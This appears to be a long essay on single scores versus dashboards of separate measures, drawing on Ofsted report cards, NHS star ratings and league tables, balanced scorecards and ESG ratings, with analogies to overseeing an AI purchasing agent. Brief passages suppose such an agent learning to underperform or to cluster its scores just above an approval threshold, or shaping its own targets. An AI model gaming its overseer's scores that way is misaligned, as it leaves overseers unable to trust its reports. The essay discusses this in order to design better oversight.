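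Report cards replaced this arrangement on 10 November 2025. Inspectors now grade six core areas: inclusion, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and wellbeing, and leadership and governance. Each area gets one of five grades, from lowest to highest: "urgent improvement", "needs attention", "expected standard", "strong standard" or "exceptional". Inspectors grade any nursery or sixth form separately, and they judge safeguarding as "met" or "not met".

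Ofsted explains each grade in writing. On one published card, it graded a school "expected standard" for achievement and wrote underneath that the school's national test results were in line with the average, with recent gains in reading and phonics. A parent might learn more from that explanation than from the grade, which most schools share.

### What 921 report cards contain

Ofsted's *Main findings* (2026) covers the 921 full inspections between the launch of report cards and 31 March 2026. In 73% of them, the school got a mixture of grades across the six core areas. In 16%, it got "expected standard" in all six, and in the remaining 11%, it got the same grade in all six, but not "expected standard".

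A year earlier, in 2024/25, 61% of the 3,269 schools with graded inspections got the same grade on all four judgements, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2025). The share of schools with identical grades then fell to 27%, but the gain in detail was smaller than this suggests. In October 2026, Tes' *Revealed* (2026), an investigation by an education magazine, found that inspectors had credited just 5% of schools with both strengths and weaknesses, although ministers had promised "nuanced and granular" insight.

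These figures are compatible because a school's grades can differ without including both a strength and a weakness. A school with "expected standard" in five areas and "strong standard" for inclusion counts as mixed but has no weakness, as does a school with four "expected standard" grades and two "needs attention" grades, which has no strength. The two extreme grades are also rare. Ofsted reports "urgent improvement" in at least one area for 4% of schools and "exceptional" for 3%. Together with Tes's 5%, this suggests that most mixed report cards combine "expected standard" with the grade just above or just below it.

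The official figures and Tes's cover different periods, so combining them gives only rough estimates. If a strength is any grade above "expected standard" and a weakness is any grade below it, about 16% of schools have neither, 5% have both, and the other 79% have one but not the other. A summary grade could therefore mislead readers by letting strengths and weaknesses offset each other only for the 5%. For the 79%, it could show whether a school has strengths or weaknesses, but not in which of the six areas.

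If that 5% held for all of England's 21,965 state schools, it would be about 1,100 schools. A parent whose child needs a lot of support would want to know if one of them was strong on achievement and weak on inclusion.

### How much each grade adds

Ofsted also publishes how often each pair of areas gets the same grade. These shares are hard to interpret alone, because "expected standard" is so common that many grades would match by chance. The last column below estimates the share that would match if grades in the two areas were unrelated, given how common each grade is in each area.

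| Pair of areas | Same grade | Same grade by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement; curriculum and teaching | 80% | 40% |
| Leadership and governance; curriculum and teaching | 80% | 43% |
| Inclusion; leadership and governance | 73% | 41% |
| Inclusion; achievement | 53% | 36% |
| Achievement; personal development and wellbeing | 47% | 36% |

Someone who knows a school's achievement grade can guess its curriculum grade fairly well, so the second grade adds little. But the achievement grade is a poor guide to the personal development grade, since the two match only slightly more often than they would by chance. The six grades together therefore give less information than six independent grades would, but clearly more than a single grade.

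Under the old system, even the differences between a school's grades were predictable. In 2024/25, 34% of schools got different grades for quality of education and personal development, and in 98% of those cases personal development was exactly one grade higher.

A school's grades may match for two reasons. The school may be about equally good in every area, since good leaders tend to hire good teachers and good teaching tends to raise results. Or the same small team of inspectors may form a general impression over two days and let it influence every grade, which is the halo effect that Kahneman's interview method was meant to prevent. The published figures fit either explanation. Ofsted could distinguish between the two explanations by having different inspectors grade different areas of the same school without conferring.

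Separate figures are more useful in the hospital group's purchasing, where savings and worker safety conflict. The group could run the same check on its agent's past reports. If two figures almost always agree, it could drop one and use the space for something the report leaves out.

### Why the two years can't be compared directly

The fall in identical grades from 61% to 27% overstates how much the inspections changed. Six grades are less likely to all match than four, even if inspectors judge schools in the same way. If each area independently had an 88% chance of matching a school's general level, all four grades would match that level in 60% of schools, and all six in only 46%. The new scale also has five steps instead of four, with different boundaries, so some schools that would once have got "good" in every area now get a mixture of "expected" and "strong".

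The schools differ as well. Inspectors had visited only 4% of schools by the end of March, and Ofsted warns that the grades are not representative. All 125 schools inspected in November 2025 had volunteered, presumably because they felt ready. But 18% of the 921 schools had been graded below "good" overall at their last full inspection, compared with 10% of all schools in August 2024. These two differences push the grades in opposite directions, and nobody can say how far they cancel out.

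By the end of the school year, Ofsted had carried out more than 3,000 inspections. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. A headline grade would have shown only that poorer areas have worse schools, whereas the separate grades show that the gap is in results and attendance, which depend heavily on children's lives outside school. An overseer has the same problem when a strike at a supplier ruins an agent's reliability figure.

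Ofsted's annual report of December 2026 uses the separate grades in a similar way. At least 85% of schools met the expected standard for leadership, but Ofsted (2026) notes that this hides large regional differences in other areas. In London, 61% of inspected schools were "strong" or "exceptional" for inclusion, against 32% in the rest of England. In the North West, 41% of secondary schools fell below the expected standard for achievement, more than three times London's rate, although the two regions have similar shares of pupils on free school meals. Ministers can use these figures to decide where to send help and what kind to send, even if parents don't read them.

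### Intervention without a total

Ofsted still has to decide which schools need outside help, and it does this without an overall grade. A grade of "urgent improvement" in any area puts a school in a category of concern. That happened to 4% of the 921 schools, and more than half of those went into "special measures", the more serious of the two categories. If a school gets "needs attention" in any area, inspectors return to look at that area and can change its grade without changing the others.

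Safeguarding is still a minimum standard, but failing it now has less effect on the other grades. Eight of the 921 schools failed it, and all eight got "urgent improvement" for leadership. A school like Caversham could still fall into a category of concern, but parents would see its good grades beside the bad one. Showing the grades separately may rarely help in practice, because Ofsted found that safeguarding was seldom the only problem.

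This is a workable model for an agent's overseer who wants to know when to step in. She can set a trigger for each dimension without adding up the scores. But the number of triggers matters, as it did with the single red signs in British hospitals. Achievement alone was below the expected standard in 30% of inspected schools, so at least that share can expect a return visit. In 2024/25 only 17% of schools fell below "good" for quality of education, the weakest of the four judgements. The scales differ, but the comparison suggests that the report card gives headteachers more to worry about than the earlier judgements did.

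### Staff, parents and the return of one grade

Early signs suggest that removing the single grade has not eased the distress, so the grade may not have been the main cause. Respondents to a survey by the National Governance Association, whose members oversee schools, described leadership teams "breaking down" under the pressure, according to Tes' *Ofsted report card inspections are 'brutal', say governors* (2026). A union leader called for "urgent relief" in Chantler-Hicks (2026), *Lucy Powell planning changes at Ofsted 'within months'*. By October, Powell, the education secretary, had asked Ofsted to go "back to the drawing board", in the words of Roberts (2026), *Is Ofsted on the brink and is there a way back?*

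This evidence doesn't prove that report cards are more stressful than headline grades, because any new inspection system is frightening in its first year and people who are angry about one are more likely to answer a survey about it. But it does suggest that the form of the report was only part of the problem. Inspectors still arrive at short notice and publish their findings, and a bad result can still end a headteacher's career. Making the consequences less severe might have reduced the stress on schools more than adding grades did.

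Ministers, unions and Ofsted were still drawing up changes in December 2026. *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported that Ofsted was also "looking at ways to try and improve" the disparities in grading. Powell wants the cards to recognise a school's context differently. That is reasonable for judging staff, who didn't choose their pupils' circumstances, but parents want to know how well children do at the school, whatever the reason. Adjusting the grade for context could make it less useful to them, unless the card also shows the unadjusted grade.

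In a YouGov poll for Ofsted before the launch, about two thirds of parents preferred the report cards to the old reports, but nobody seems to have measured yet whether the cards change which schools parents choose. American families responded more to nursing homes' star ratings than they had to separate measures, so English parents might have acted more readily on a single grade. Tes' *Reform considers return to single-phrase Ofsted grades* (September 2026) reported that Reform UK, a right-wing party, was considering bringing the single grade back.

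### What hospitals did for their stars

The National Health Service (NHS) had already tried a single score for hospitals. From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) between zero and three stars every year. The stars depended mostly on a few key targets, largely about waiting times, and partly on a broader balanced scorecard. Three-star trusts gained freedom from central control. Chief executives of zero-star trusts could lose their jobs, and several did.

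Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Some of the improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients in emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004, according to the hospitals' figures, the share had fallen to 5.3%.

Other evidence suggested that those figures overstated performance. For 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients were in and out within four hours, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients said they were. Patients may misremember how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Bevan and Hood collected reports of hospitals that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when a patient came in.

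Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A chart of response times should normally fall smoothly on either side of its peak, but in some services it spiked just before eight minutes and dropped suddenly just after. Some of that could be honest effort, since a crew that is nearly late will hurry. But inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also had room to decide which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

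In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients' first appointments without falsifying any figures. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's clinical director told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their vision over two years as a result. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of multiple tasks predicts this danger, which is also an example of Goodhart's law.

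Bevan and Hood also describe two subtler effects. A manager who expects this year's result to become next year's target has reason not to do too well, and a hospital that has safely passed a threshold gains nothing by improving further. An agent whose overseer approves every plan that scores at least 6 could learn both behaviors if training rewards approvals. The overseer could look for early signs as the ambulance inspectors did, by plotting a year of scores and checking for a cluster just above 6.

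Separate measures would have helped in only some of these cases. A separate measure of delayed follow-ups would have exposed the trouble in Bristol. Reporting ambulance response times separately would have changed nothing, because the false figure was already a separate measure before it became part of a star rating. People tampered with it because of the reward attached to it. Bevan and Hood therefore proposed more audits and less predictable measurement, so that nobody knows which week will be measured.

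Their evidence shows that gaming happened, but it is weaker on how much of the improvement was fake. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), compared English hospitals with those elsewhere in the United Kingdom, which shared the health system's history but did not have the same targets. They found that the targets cut long waits for planned treatment in England with no apparent decline in other aspects of care. So the star ratings probably achieved much of what the government wanted on average, although some hospitals cheated and some patients went blind. Anyone who rewards an agent by a score should expect a similar mixture, and average figures will show the gains more readily than the harm.

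### How the new league tables work

The government brought rankings back in September 2025 and promised new ones every quarter. It argues that taxpayers are entitled to see what extra health spending has bought, and that comparison will push weak trusts to catch up. The best trusts can earn more autonomy, such as spending surplus money on equipment and buildings. Trusts with persistently poor results can expect prompt intervention. Wes Streeting, the health secretary, promised "no more rewards for failure" when he announced the policy, as Elkeles and Taylor (2025) recall in a blog for NHS Providers, which represents the trusts.

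Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on each of its metrics, such as waits for planned care. The plain average of these is the trust's average metric score. NHS England also puts each trust in one of four segments, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). It ranks trusts by segment first, then by average metric score within each segment.

The order of those two steps matters because of a rule known as the financial override. A trust that runs a deficit, or needs special funding to avoid one, can't be placed in a better segment than 3, however good its care. Take three invented trusts:

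| Trust | Average metric score | In deficit | Segment | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.6 | yes | 3 | 3rd |
| Y | 1.9 | no | 1 | 1st |
| Z | 2.3 | no | 2 | 2nd |

Trust X has the best average but comes last. The rule responsible sets a floor on finances instead of safety, and a trust that falls below it stays in the table but is limited in how high it can rank. The government has reason to want this rule, since overspending by one trust takes money from the others. A patient who wants an operation has little reason to care about it. The average metric score alone would be a better guide for her than the rank, which is less useful than it looks.

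The average can also combine a bad winter with a good spring, because some metrics are monthly and others quarterly or yearly. A strong trust that takes over a struggling neighbour inherits its long waits and drops down the table. The trusts also do different work. Specialist hospitals for eyes, bones and cancer, which don't have to run a general emergency department, took the top three places among acute trusts in the first tables. NHS England itself warns that a higher-ranked trust isn't necessarily better.

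### The trust that could be 3rd or 90th

NHS England publishes an interval around each average and illustrates it with two trusts. Trust 17 comes first, with an average of 1.3 and an interval from 1.1 to 1.5. Trust 25, which is in the top segment, has an interval from 1.4 to 2.6, so its rank could be anywhere from 3rd to 90th.

An interval like this usually reflects how precisely somebody measured something, as in an opinion poll. Here it mainly reflects how uneven the trust is. The standard formula for a 95% interval around an average of n scores is

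average ± 1.96 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation, or how much the scores differ from one another. Suppose a trust has 16 metrics and scores 1 on eight of them and 3 on the other eight. Its average is 2, s is about 1.03, and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5. A trust that scores 2 on all 16 has the same average and an interval of zero width. The first trust's figures could be perfectly accurate and the second's could be full of errors, and the intervals would come out the same.

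Anyone can calculate Trust 25's rank exactly from the published scores, so it isn't uncertain in the ordinary sense. The interval makes more sense as an estimate of how much the average might have moved if NHS England had picked another set of similar metrics. That choice would hardly matter for a trust that performs evenly across areas, but it could move Trust 25, which does very well in many areas and badly in a few, by almost 90 places. That is a fair warning about the ranking, since nobody claims that the chosen metrics are the only sensible ones.

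NHS England suggests that readers use the interval to spot a trust that looks strong overall but struggles in one area, such as waits for surgery. A wide interval can hint at such a problem, but to find it the reader has to open the individual scores, which the same website shows in red, amber and green. Putting the worst metric beside the rank would be simpler. The interval is also easy to misread. In one sentence of its explanation, NHS England switches from comparing Trust 17 with Trust 57 to comparing it with Trust 18, and treats 1.7 as lower than 1.5.

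An agent's report could use a simpler version of this idea. The purchasing agent could print the range of its ratings next to each plan's score, giving 1 to 10 for plan A's 6.3 and 5 to 6 for plan B's 5.3. Calling these ranges "95% confidence" would suggest a precision they don't have.

### Who the rankings are for

In *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025), published by the health charity Nuffield Trust, Thea Stein accepts that patients need good information but objects that the tables' calculations omit many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival. The same objection would apply to a dashboard with the same metrics. If hospitals respond to the tables as they did to the earlier star ratings, they will prioritise waiting times over survival.

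The King's Fund, a health research charity, objects to the ranking itself. It found no consistent relationship between a trust's rankings on four-hour emergency waits, 18-week waits for planned treatment and 28-day cancer diagnosis. In schools, by contrast, grades tend to move together. When measures are unrelated, an average loses much more information, and the equal weights that Dawes defended have more influence on which trust ranks highest. A trust can also be too large a unit to rank. Manchester's trust, for example, runs ten hospitals, and a patient will go to one of them.

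The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026), published in November, re-examines the tables' design after a year of use. It identifies five problems in the most recent results for acute trusts and, according to the summary by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026), concludes that the tables must be built more simply and consistently to give a meaningful picture. This demand is milder than the King's Fund's because a ranking could meet it. For example, ranking trusts on their average score and reporting the deficit separately would be simpler than the present method and would no longer put trust X behind trust Z.

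Few patients may notice whether hospitals publish a dashboard or a single score. NHS Providers points to research in which patients mostly chose a hospital on their family doctor's advice or their own past experience, and those from the poorest areas were the least likely to choose at all. Telling more patients that they had a choice did little to make hospitals improve, because few used it. The King's Fund thinks the underlying dashboard might serve the public better, and treats national health leaders as a separate audience with its own needs.

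Those leaders are the readers certain to act on the rankings, and their decisions can change what the next ranking measures. The health economist Catia Nicodemo warns that a low rank could drive away patients and make staff reluctant to work at a hospital, which would make it harder for the hospital to improve its rank. A hospital group that ranked several purchasing agents could accidentally reinforce its own ranking in a similar way. If it gave the top agent the large, simple contracts and the others the awkward ones, the agents' results would soon make the original ranking look more accurate than it was.

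## Company reporting: profit, scorecards and sustainability ratings

Companies had a single score long before hospitals and schools did, because investors judge them largely by profit and share price. The economist Michael Jensen defended this practice in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argued that a board that gives a manager several goals can't hold her to any of them unless it says how much of one is worth giving up for another.

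One of his examples is a manager who has to increase both profit and market share. The two rise together for a while, but eventually the firm can win more customers only by selling at a loss. After that, the manager can raise either figure only by lowering the other, and her instructions don't cover that choice. She can excuse a fall in either figure by pointing to the other.

### Jensen's case for a single goal

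Jensen's argument has two steps that people often run together. The first is a point of logic. Nobody can maximise two things that conflict, so a manager needs a formula

V = f(x, y, …)

that turns each combination of results into one value. The x and y can stand for anything, including clean rivers or safe factories. Fleurbaey's argument that consistent choices imply a hidden score rests on much the same idea.

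The second step is Jensen's economic claim that V should be the long-run market value of the whole firm, including its debt as well as its shares. Suppose a firm buys rubber for $8, turns it into gloves at no further cost and sells them for $10. Because the supplier and the customer both traded willingly, the rubber was worth at most $8 to the supplier and the gloves were worth at least $10 to the customer. The firm therefore added at least $2 of value, and its profit is a fair sign that it did something useful.

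This reasoning fails if the factory also does $3 of damage to a river and pays nothing for it. The profit is still $2, but people as a whole may be $1 worse off. Jensen accepted that his conclusion holds only if every effect has a price and no firm has a monopoly, and he left it to governments to correct the exceptions. That is reasonable when a government can see the harm and can tax or ban it, but less helpful when a hospital in one country buys gloves from a factory in another where nobody enforces the safety rules.

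Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a different reply in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argued that shareholders care about things besides money, and that it can cost less to avoid a harm than to repair it. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about shootings might prefer the company to stop selling the magazines, because giving their share of the profit to gun-control campaigns would probably achieve less. Hart and Zingales don't dispute Jensen's first step, but they change what goes into V.

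The first step is also slightly too strong. A manager with several goals and no stated trade-off can still be wrong. If the purchasing agent had proposed plan D or E, which were worse than other plans on every dimension, the head of procurement could have rejected it without any weights. A floor on worker safety would let her reject plan A too. But Jensen is right about the plans left once an agent has removed every plan that another one beats, because an overseer without weights or floors has no grounds for objecting to any of them.

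None of this determines what a report should look like. Even if the hospital gave its agent a single goal, with one point of worker safety counting as $100,000 of savings, it would need separate figures for savings and safety to check that the agent had used that rate.

### Dials without a total

Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in 1992 because they thought that accounting figures such as return on investment could mislead executives about innovation and steady improvement. They compared the scorecard to the dials in an aeroplane cockpit, which give a pilot complex information at a glance.

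Separate measures are worth reporting only if they show different things. Marshall Meyer points out in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002) that companies' measures usually do. Across large numbers of firms, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively.

The cockpit comparison is less helpful when someone has to trade one measure against another. Altitude and fuel each have a safe range, so a pilot rarely has to decide how much fuel to give up for another thousand feet. Meyer adds that pilots know in advance how their aircraft must perform, whereas competitors can suddenly change what a firm must do to earn a good return.

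Jensen objected that the balanced scorecard gives no score, and called it a dashboard or instrument panel. He accepted that executives could use it to understand their business. He quoted a senior manager at a large financial institution who said the company had never worked out how to judge performance with its scorecard. Divisions used it to report to their superiors, and their standing still depended on whether they hit their profit targets.

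Kaplan and Norton were cautious about tying the scorecard to pay. In a conversation that Meyer quotes, Kaplan says that companies should hesitate, and run the measures for several months or even a year before linking them to pay. Meyer thinks that finding the right measures wouldn't solve the problem, because anybody who decides that one employee deserves a bigger bonus than another is reducing performance to one dimension. People will game any formula that combines the measures, and if supervisors combine them by judgement instead, people won't understand how their results led to their pay.

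Kaplan later made a case for judgement. Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, describe pay that could take the form

w = s + bp + β(σ)p

Here s is a fixed salary, p is measured performance and b is the bonus rate in the contract. The last term is a further bonus whose rate, β, depends on σ, the circumstances that both sides saw but could not prove in court. After a dock strike, for instance, a manager might count late deliveries less heavily. She can do this only if the people she judges trust her to do it fairly, and in the model that trust comes from repeated dealings. It isn't obvious what would create such trust between an overseer and an AI agent.

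Gibbons and Kaplan also think much of the benefit comes from arguing over which measures to use. Brian Baker, who ran Mobil's American refining and marketing business, said a competitor with his scorecard couldn't make it work because they hadn't put in the hours of effort behind it. This is weak evidence, since Baker was praising his own system at a conference about balanced scorecards, but it fits the finding by Choi, Hecht and Tayler that people who helped choose a strategy were less likely to mistake its measures for the goal.

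### A bank that left the weights to supervisors

*Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) provides the best field evidence on what happens when supervisors combine the measures by judgement. It covers several years of the bonus plan for branch managers at a large international retail bank, which it calls Global Financial Services. In the mid-1990s, the bank replaced its formula for these bonuses with a balanced scorecard and let supervisors decide how much each measure should count.

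The supervisors put most of the weight on financial results. They ignored some measures on the scorecard, considered factors that weren't on it, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Measures with a target counted more than measures without one. Among the financial and customer measures, objective figures also counted more than opinions, and measures built from several indicators counted more than single items.

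The supervisors did not give extra weight to the non-financial measures that predicted later financial results, although economic theory suggests they should have. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer conclude that psychology explains the supervisors' choices at least as well as economics does. Their behavior resembled that of evaluators who neglected unfamiliar measures in laboratory experiments, but these supervisors knew the branches and were deciding real bonuses.

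Branch managers complained of favouritism and said they couldn't tell what would earn a bonus. The bank eventually dropped the scorecard and went back to a formula, this time based solely on revenue.

This case does not prove that a single number works better. The bank chose revenue because people could understand it and couldn't accuse anybody of favouritism, but revenue is a rather poor measure of a branch. A manager can raise it by selling products that cost more to run than they bring in. Some of the supervisors' unofficial criteria may also have been sensible, since a scorecard can't list everything that matters. The evidence also comes from one company, and there was no similar bank that kept its old plan to compare it with.

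The case does show that a balanced list of measures can lead to unbalanced decisions without anyone saying so. If the head of procurement approves contracts from a dashboard, the weight she gives each measure could drift in the same way, and a supplier or an agent would have to guess it. She could prevent some of this by writing down her main reason for each approval, so that someone could later check whether the same reasons kept recurring.

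In a wider survey, *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003) found that firms using a balanced scorecard process were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but that using one had almost no association with economic performance. Among firms with similar strategies, those that made more use of a broad set of measures, particularly non-financial ones, had higher stock returns. This gives some support to measuring widely, but successful firms may have more money to spend on measurement, so the higher returns don't show that broad measurement improves performance.

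Scorecards may disappoint partly because few companies test whether better scores on measures such as employee satisfaction lead to better results. In a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Coming Up Short on Nonfinancial Performance Measurement* (2003), Ittner and Larcker report that only 23% of the 157 companies they surveyed did so consistently. Without a test, managers can argue for whichever measures make them look good. A hospital could run such a test by checking whether the agent's past reliability ratings had predicted late deliveries.

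### Several goals in executives' pay

Some companies avoid the bank's problem by publishing the weight they give each measure. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a car manufacturer that based 40% of its executives' bonuses on warranty repairs per 100 vehicles, 20% on customer surveys and the rest on other measures. Executives there know how to trade one measure off against another, though the weights may be poorly chosen.

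Companies also have understandable reasons for measuring performance by more than profit. In *The choice of performance measures in annual bonus contracts* (1997), Ittner, Larcker and Rajan found that chief executives' bonuses depended more on non-financial measures when the financial ones were noisy, when the firm's strategy relied on innovation, and when the industry was regulated. This is roughly what Banker and Datar's theory recommends, since it gives noisy measures less weight.

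The evidence on social and environmental goals is less favourable. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined chief executives' pay at the hundred or so largest American companies. About half tied some pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures, which concern a company's conduct beyond its finances. These measures mostly covered a few aspects of a few groups' welfare, such as workforce diversity, and left out others, such as workers' pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that executives who chase the listed goals may neglect the unlisted ones, as multitask theory predicts, and that this could leave the people the goals were meant to help worse off overall.

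Their second objection is that outsiders could hardly ever tell whether the ESG part of a bonus rewarded real performance. Companies often listed several goals without saying how much each counted or what result would earn the money. Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett later compared ESG targets with financial targets at large American companies. About 22% of the companies missed all their financial targets, but only about 2% missed all their ESG targets. The more likely reason seems to be that boards set easier targets where nobody was checking, though companies may simply be much better at meeting ESG goals than financial ones.

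These studies are of pay negotiations, in which executives have some influence over how boards judge them. A purchasing agent doesn't negotiate, but it could have similar influence if the hospital let it propose its own measures or targets. More generally, a vague list lacks both the explicit trade-off of a single score and the separate, checkable results of a dashboard.

### Putting harm into the profit figure

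If profit misleads because some harms have no price, a company could estimate prices for those harms and subtract them from its profit. A Harvard Business School group led by George Serafeim began developing impact-weighted accounts based on this idea in 2019. The accounts convert effects on workers, customers and the environment into money, so that these effects can be reported alongside revenue and costs.

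The French food company Danone used a simple method to adjust its earnings for one kind of harm, greenhouse gas emissions. In its results for 2019, it reported ordinary earnings of €3.85 per share and "carbon-adjusted" earnings of about €2.40. For the adjusted figure, Danone charged itself €35 for each tonne emitted across its whole supply chain. Emissions were about 27 million tonnes, most of them from farming, so the charge was roughly €950 million, or about €1.45 for each of some 650 million shares.

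The result depends heavily on the €35 price. The table repeats the calculation with two other prices, converted at the exchange rate of the time. The Harvard group has used about $114 a tonne, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of damage.

| Price per tonne of carbon dioxide | Carbon cost per share | Earnings per share after carbon |
|---|---|---|
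| €35 (Danone) | €1.45 | €2.40 |
| €102 (Harvard group) | €4.24 | –€0.39 |
| €170 (Environmental Protection Agency) | €7.06 | –€3.21 |

Danone's healthy profit becomes a loss when carbon is priced at a little over €90 a tonne, and serious estimates of carbon's cost fall both above and below that. Much of the disagreement is about how much to discount harm to people in the future, rather than about the climate. The agency's own figure ranged from $120 to $340 depending on that discount. A reader who sees only the €2.40 accepts Danone's answer to how much future harm should count, probably without knowing that the figure depends on it.

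Carbon is also one of the easier harms to price, since a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Prices for injuries or lost years of life are often based on what people would pay to avoid them. Poor people can pay less, so an unadjusted method puts a lower price on injuring a worker in a poor country, much as the Human Development Index implied a very low value for a year of life in Zimbabwe. Harm can also be counted more than once along a supply chain, as when the farm, Danone and the supermarket each subtract the cost of the same cow's emissions from profit.

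Even so, Danone's method has the advantage of being easier to dispute than a bonus plan with hidden weights. Anyone who knows the number of tonnes can substitute another price, as the table does. Similarly, if an agent reported plan A as "$1 million saved, minus $900,000 for worker safety", the head of procurement could dispute the $900,000 as long as the report also gave the injury rate and the price per injury.

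### Why six raters disagree about the same firm

Investors who don't want to price each harm themselves can buy an ESG rating, but the agencies that sell these ratings disagree far more than credit rating agencies do. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings have a correlation of about 0.99. A company that one agency placed in the top tenth could be below average according to another.

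Two raters can disagree in three ways. They may cover different subjects, a difference Berg and colleagues call scope. For example, one may include lobbying while the other leaves it out. They may measure the same subject differently, with one judging how a firm treats its workers by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases against the firm. Or they may weight the same measurements differently.

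To separate these, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption, and health and safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category, then estimated the weights that best reproduced its overall ratings. The reconstructed formulas accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the real ratings, so the researchers could use them to compare the agencies piece by piece. Measurement caused 56% of the disagreement, scope 38%, and weights only 6%.

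The weights didn't matter much, even though they differed a great deal between agencies. The three most important categories for KLD, one of the agencies, were climate risk, product safety and executives' pay, while for Moody's they were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Dawes would have expected the weights to matter little, except for lopsided companies.

People who dislike single scores often blame the weights and suggest publishing the parts instead. For these ratings, that would deal with the 6%. Two dashboards would still cover different subjects, and would still give different figures for the same one. The parts actually agree less than the totals do:

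| What the agencies rated | Average correlation between agencies |
|---|---|
| The company overall | 0.54 |
| Environment | 0.53 |
| Social matters | 0.42 |
| Governance | 0.30 |
| Energy use | 0.38 |
| Water use | 0.36 |

Some of the disagreements are hard to excuse. Whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board is public record, but the agencies' scores for it had a correlation of 0.59. Two of the agencies tended to reach opposite conclusions on indigenous people's rights.

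The overall environmental ratings may agree better than the ratings for water or energy because errors cancel out when an agency adds up many categories. If two categories reflect the same underlying quality, each has a correlation of r between agencies, and the errors are unrelated, then the correlation between the two-category averages is

2r / (1 + r)

With r at 0.36, this gives 0.53. Ten such categories would give 0.85, but the agencies combine many categories and still fall far below that. So either the categories don't reflect one quality, or an agency's errors tend to be in the same direction across categories.

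Berg and colleagues found evidence of the second. A company that got a high score from an agency in one category was more likely to get high scores from that agency in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category. It is a halo effect, which may also explain the matching grades on English schools' report cards, and it can make the scores on a dashboard seem to confirm one another.

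A hospital that distrusts plan A's rating of 1 for worker safety would therefore learn more from a second rating by somebody who used other records and hadn't seen the first than from more of the same agent's ratings, which would add little. If the two ratings differed, the report could print both.

If all raters had to use one method, they would agree but could still be wrong. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose such a requirement because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. They also find that the ratings contain some real information despite the noise. Berg (2025), in a later piece also called *Aggregate Confusion*, would rather standardise what companies disclose and leave raters free to interpret it. Berg expects the disagreement to last because no later event will reveal a company's true ESG rating, whereas credit ratings can eventually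 be checked against whether companies defaulted.

### What European law now requires

The European Union has taken something close to this approach. Its regulation on ESG ratings, which has applied since 2 July 2026, puts agencies that sell ratings in the EU under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority. Agencies may choose their own rating methods. They may publish separate ratings for environmental, social and governance matters, and may also publish a combined rating if they disclose how much weight each of the three has in it.

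The agency must also explain its methods and say whether a rating concerns the financial risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. Saying what a rating covers may prove more useful than disclosing the weights, because many buyers assume that a high rating means a company does little harm, when it may only mean that the harm is unlikely to cost shareholders anything. Berg and colleagues' results suggest that disclosing the weights will explain little of the disagreement, and the weights of three broad headings reveal less than those of 64 categories.

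The EU's rules for companies' own sustainability reports have become narrower over the same period. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to publish a large dashboard of separate disclosures on matters such as emissions, pollution and working conditions, with no overall score. Each company decides which of these matters are significant enough to report, and an outside auditor checks the report. The first companies reported under the directive in 2025.

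Businesses complained about the cost, and the EU delayed reporting for the next groups of companies by two years. In February 2026 it narrowed the directive to cover, for financial years from 2027, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. That excludes most of the roughly 50,000 companies the original rules would have covered. EFRAG, the body that drafts the detailed standards, had also proposed cutting the number of compulsory data points by 61%.

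Fewer data points could make the reports easier to read, and the laboratory work on hospital choices gives some support for this. Exempting whole companies could make ratings less consistent, because raters fill gaps with estimates, which can differ. A European glove factory with 800 workers, for example, will have no duty under the directive to publish its injury figures. A purchasing agent would have to make disclosure a condition of the contract or leave that line of its report blank.

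## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

No published experiment appears to have shown one group of overseers a single score for an AI agent's work and another group a dashboard. The closest studies varied other things, such as whether a fault was visible, how often people had to approve the agent's actions, or how an AI monitor received the agent's records. The overseers were people in some of these studies and AI models in others. Findings about one may not hold for the other because, unlike models, people get tired and may know things about their organisation that no log contains.

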